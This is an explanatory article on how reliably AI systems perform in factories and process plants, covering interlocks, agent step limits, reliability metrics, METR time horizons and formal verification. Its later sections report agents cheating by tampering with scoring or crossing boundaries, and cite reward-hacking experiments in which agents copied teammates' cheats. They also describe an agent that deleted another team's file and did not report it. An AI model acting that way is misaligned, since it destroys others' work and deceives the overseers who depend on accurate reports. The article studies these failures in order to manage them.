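The running time is also limited evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, 840 hours without a failure rules out only failures that happen more often than about once in 280 hours, or 12 days. Four years without a failure extends this to about once in 16 months. If the model caused a dangerous state once in 16 months, and an interlock failed to act one time in 100, a dangerous state would get past the interlock about once in 130 years. But this assumes that the model and the interlock fail independently, and both could fail at once if they read the same faulty level sensor.

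Because they were cautious, the companies spent 18 months and public money on two valves. A plant with hundreds of such loops could not afford this for each one unless later projects were much cheaper. ENEOS hopes to use the method in its polymerisation plant next, and expects that process to be difficult.

### Robots and agents in factories

Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, but a robot guided by a learned model can handle parts whose position varies. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. At 72 parts an hour, a robot that only just met this target could misplace seven in a ten-hour shift. That is tolerable if a simple sensor checks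 each part before the welder starts. The sensor would then do the same job as the interlocks at Yokkaichi.

Hyundai, whose union objected to humanoid robots in January 2026, also plans to start them on a modest task. From 2028, robots at its Georgia plant would begin by arranging parts in the order the line needs them. A misplaced part causes a delay or a wrong fitting, and people further down the line can catch it.

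A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searching records, running software and sending the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 agents that companies were using or piloting. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields. A manufacturer can use the same kind of agent for purchasing or fault reports without connecting it to production machinery.

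Tan and Hoffmann describe process-plant assistants that answer operators' questions and recommend how to handle unusual situations. They worry that an assistant trained on general engineering knowledge could, if asked, explain how to run a process in an unsafe condition that looks more profitable, even though the plant's procedures contain no such instruction. Rules on the settings would catch some of this advice, but an operator in manual control can enter it directly.

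### How firms limit agents

Firms that deploy agents outside factories have chosen limits similar to ENEOS's. Among the systems for which Pan and colleagues had data, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. In 16 of 20 case studies, the firm had set the sequence of work in advance. Some agents could read a live system but not change it. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy where their changes went through automatic checks before release.

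The short runs make sense because an early mistake can spoil the steps after it, as it can in a long chain of factory steps. In a run of a hundred steps, a check after every ten keeps a mistake in the first ten from spoiling the other ninety.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found similar restraint in twelve companies' software work. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, seven companies had reached level 1 in production, four level 2 and one level 3. At level 2, agents did bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, whose results people could check. All twelve companies had capable agents and differed mainly in whether they could limit the agents' inputs and outputs.

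Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and studied firms that had got agents working, so the step counts may not be typical. They collected the data in 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Their observation that teams shorten an agent's task to make it reliable is more likely to remain true than the figures.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An agent's average score doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time, which is what a factory most needs to know. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds nine times out of ten on every task. Both are 90% accurate. A plant can use the first agent safely by giving it only the tasks it does well, but it can't safely give the second agent any task.

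Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The first agent scores 1 on every task and the second scores 0.64. The researchers also measure how well an agent copes with small changes, whether it is confident only when it is right, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. They report harm separately, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

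Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Some models still failed when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so the most capable model isn't always the best choice for repetitive work. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026, and neither set of tasks resembles a production line.

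*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for agents that act on the world. A software agent can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but damage in a workshop is harder to undo, so an equally reliable agent does more lasting harm there.

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly software work with results that a computer can check. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to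 measure.

A production line that failed half the time would close within a day, so a factory needs the horizon at a much higher success rate. METR assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (H ÷ t)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, H the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls. Suppose H is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, which makes k about 0.86.

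| Required success rate | Longest task, if H is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 19 seconds |

The lower rows are rough estimates. METR says it publishes no 99% horizon because an accurate one would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort it. METR (2026) also acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately. The 99% horizon may therefore be much longer or shorter than five minutes, but it is almost certainly far below 16 hours.

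A model's success rate at its 50% horizon can vary widely from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near its own horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plant that identified the tasks in the first third could use the model well beyond the lengths in the table.

Work inside companies may be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their own staff's work with estimates based on METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is a commentator who set out to criticise such forecasts, but the gap fits METR's warning that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. In its update, METR also found that models were weaker where success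 depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Agents can also appear to succeed by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free storage space, deleted a file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

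These rates can differ widely between models from the same supplier. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other in November, and they cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs respectively. A plant that swapped one for the other would therefore have good reason to retest the whole system.

A cautious manufacturer that wants to freeze a language model and run it on its own computers needs one with downloadable weights. Such models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The models that cheated least run on their suppliers' servers, where the supplier can change or withdraw them.

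### Letting AI write the controller

A plant can avoid much of this by using AI before production starts. Most machines run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that follow explicit rules such as "close the press only if the guard is shut". Siemens, for example, sells an assistant that drafts code for them. Engineers read the draft and test it on a simulated machine before installing it. The language model has no part in running the line, so it doesn't matter that its answers vary. The installed code does the same thing every time, and an auditor can read it.

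Testing such code covers only the situations that someone tries. A controller with 30 on-off inputs has about a billion combinations, which a computer testing a thousand a second could cover in 12 days. With 60 inputs, it would take more than 36 million years, even ignoring the order of events.

Formal verification replaces these trials with a mathematical proof. An engineer writes a property, such as "the press never closes while the guard is open", and a proof checker confirms that the code satisfies it for every input the proof covers. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years, and the one for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write proofs as well as code, which could make the method affordable for ordinary machines.

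Formal proof suits interlocks, whose rules are short and exact. Proof also makes it harder for an agent to cheat by writing code that passes known tests but fails elsewhere, because a sound proof checker accepts only a valid proof. The agent could still prove a weaker property than the plant needs, so a person should write the property and keep the agent from editing it.

A proof depends on its assumptions. If the sensor on the guard sticks, the press can close with the guard open even though the code behaves exactly as proved. Nobody can define a bad scratch exactly enough to prove that a program recognises every one, either. Proved code could therefore take over the rules and limits around a learned model, while the model keeps the work that no rule describes.

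### Does demand for reliability improve the AI or only confine it?

One view is that cautious buyers make AI more dependable, because when they refuse a model that behaves oddly, the supplier has to train a better one. Yokkaichi supports this, since the team sent the model back for more training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain. Developers of general models also seem able to improve the qualities they work on. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had become noticeably better at judging their own confidence and at keeping to rules, but not much more consistent. They take this as a sign that developers had worked on confidence and rule-keeping.

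The opposing view is that buyers only constrain the AI, without improving it. Most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies used an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its parameters, and made it reliable with step limits, restricted access and human approval. The model's developer may never learn which behaviour these controls were meant to contain. A rule that excludes a whole class of model, as the European draft does for generative AI in critical medicine manufacture, also gives suppliers little reason to improve that class for factories.

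Buyers can also set the wrong requirements, because they test what they can measure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. A factory that pays for an agent's work whenever it passes a fixed acceptance test creates the same incentive.

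A controller for two valves has no test to cheat, but its buyer may still overlook some failures. The published results from Yokkaichi cover product quality, steam and manual takeovers, but not valve wear or whether operators can still do the job by hand. The fallback depends on someone who can steer the column through a storm by hand, which staff who joined after 2022 may never have done.

Both views can be right because they fit different kinds of AI. A model trained for one process has the buyer's demands built into its reward, so they change the model itself. A general language model serves millions of customers, so one manufacturer's demands usually change only the system built around the model. Either approach may give the plant a dependable system, but the second stops being dependable if somebody removes the limits around the model to save labour.

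Testing successive models without a buyer's limits on what they can do would show whether the models themselves are becoming more dependable. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues come close to this because they did not impose any one buyer's limits, and the small gains they found up to mid-2026 support the sceptical view of general agents. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI models suggest that models may now be improving on at least one kind of failure. Buyers may not deserve the credit, however, because cheating also spoils training, and developers have their own reasons to prevent it.

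Manufacturers could make their demands harder to game by checking a random sample of finished work in ways the agent can't predict, and by reading the record of the agent's steps as well as the result. They should also keep rejected work away from other agents, because in Vaid's experiments most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when it was labelled "rejected".
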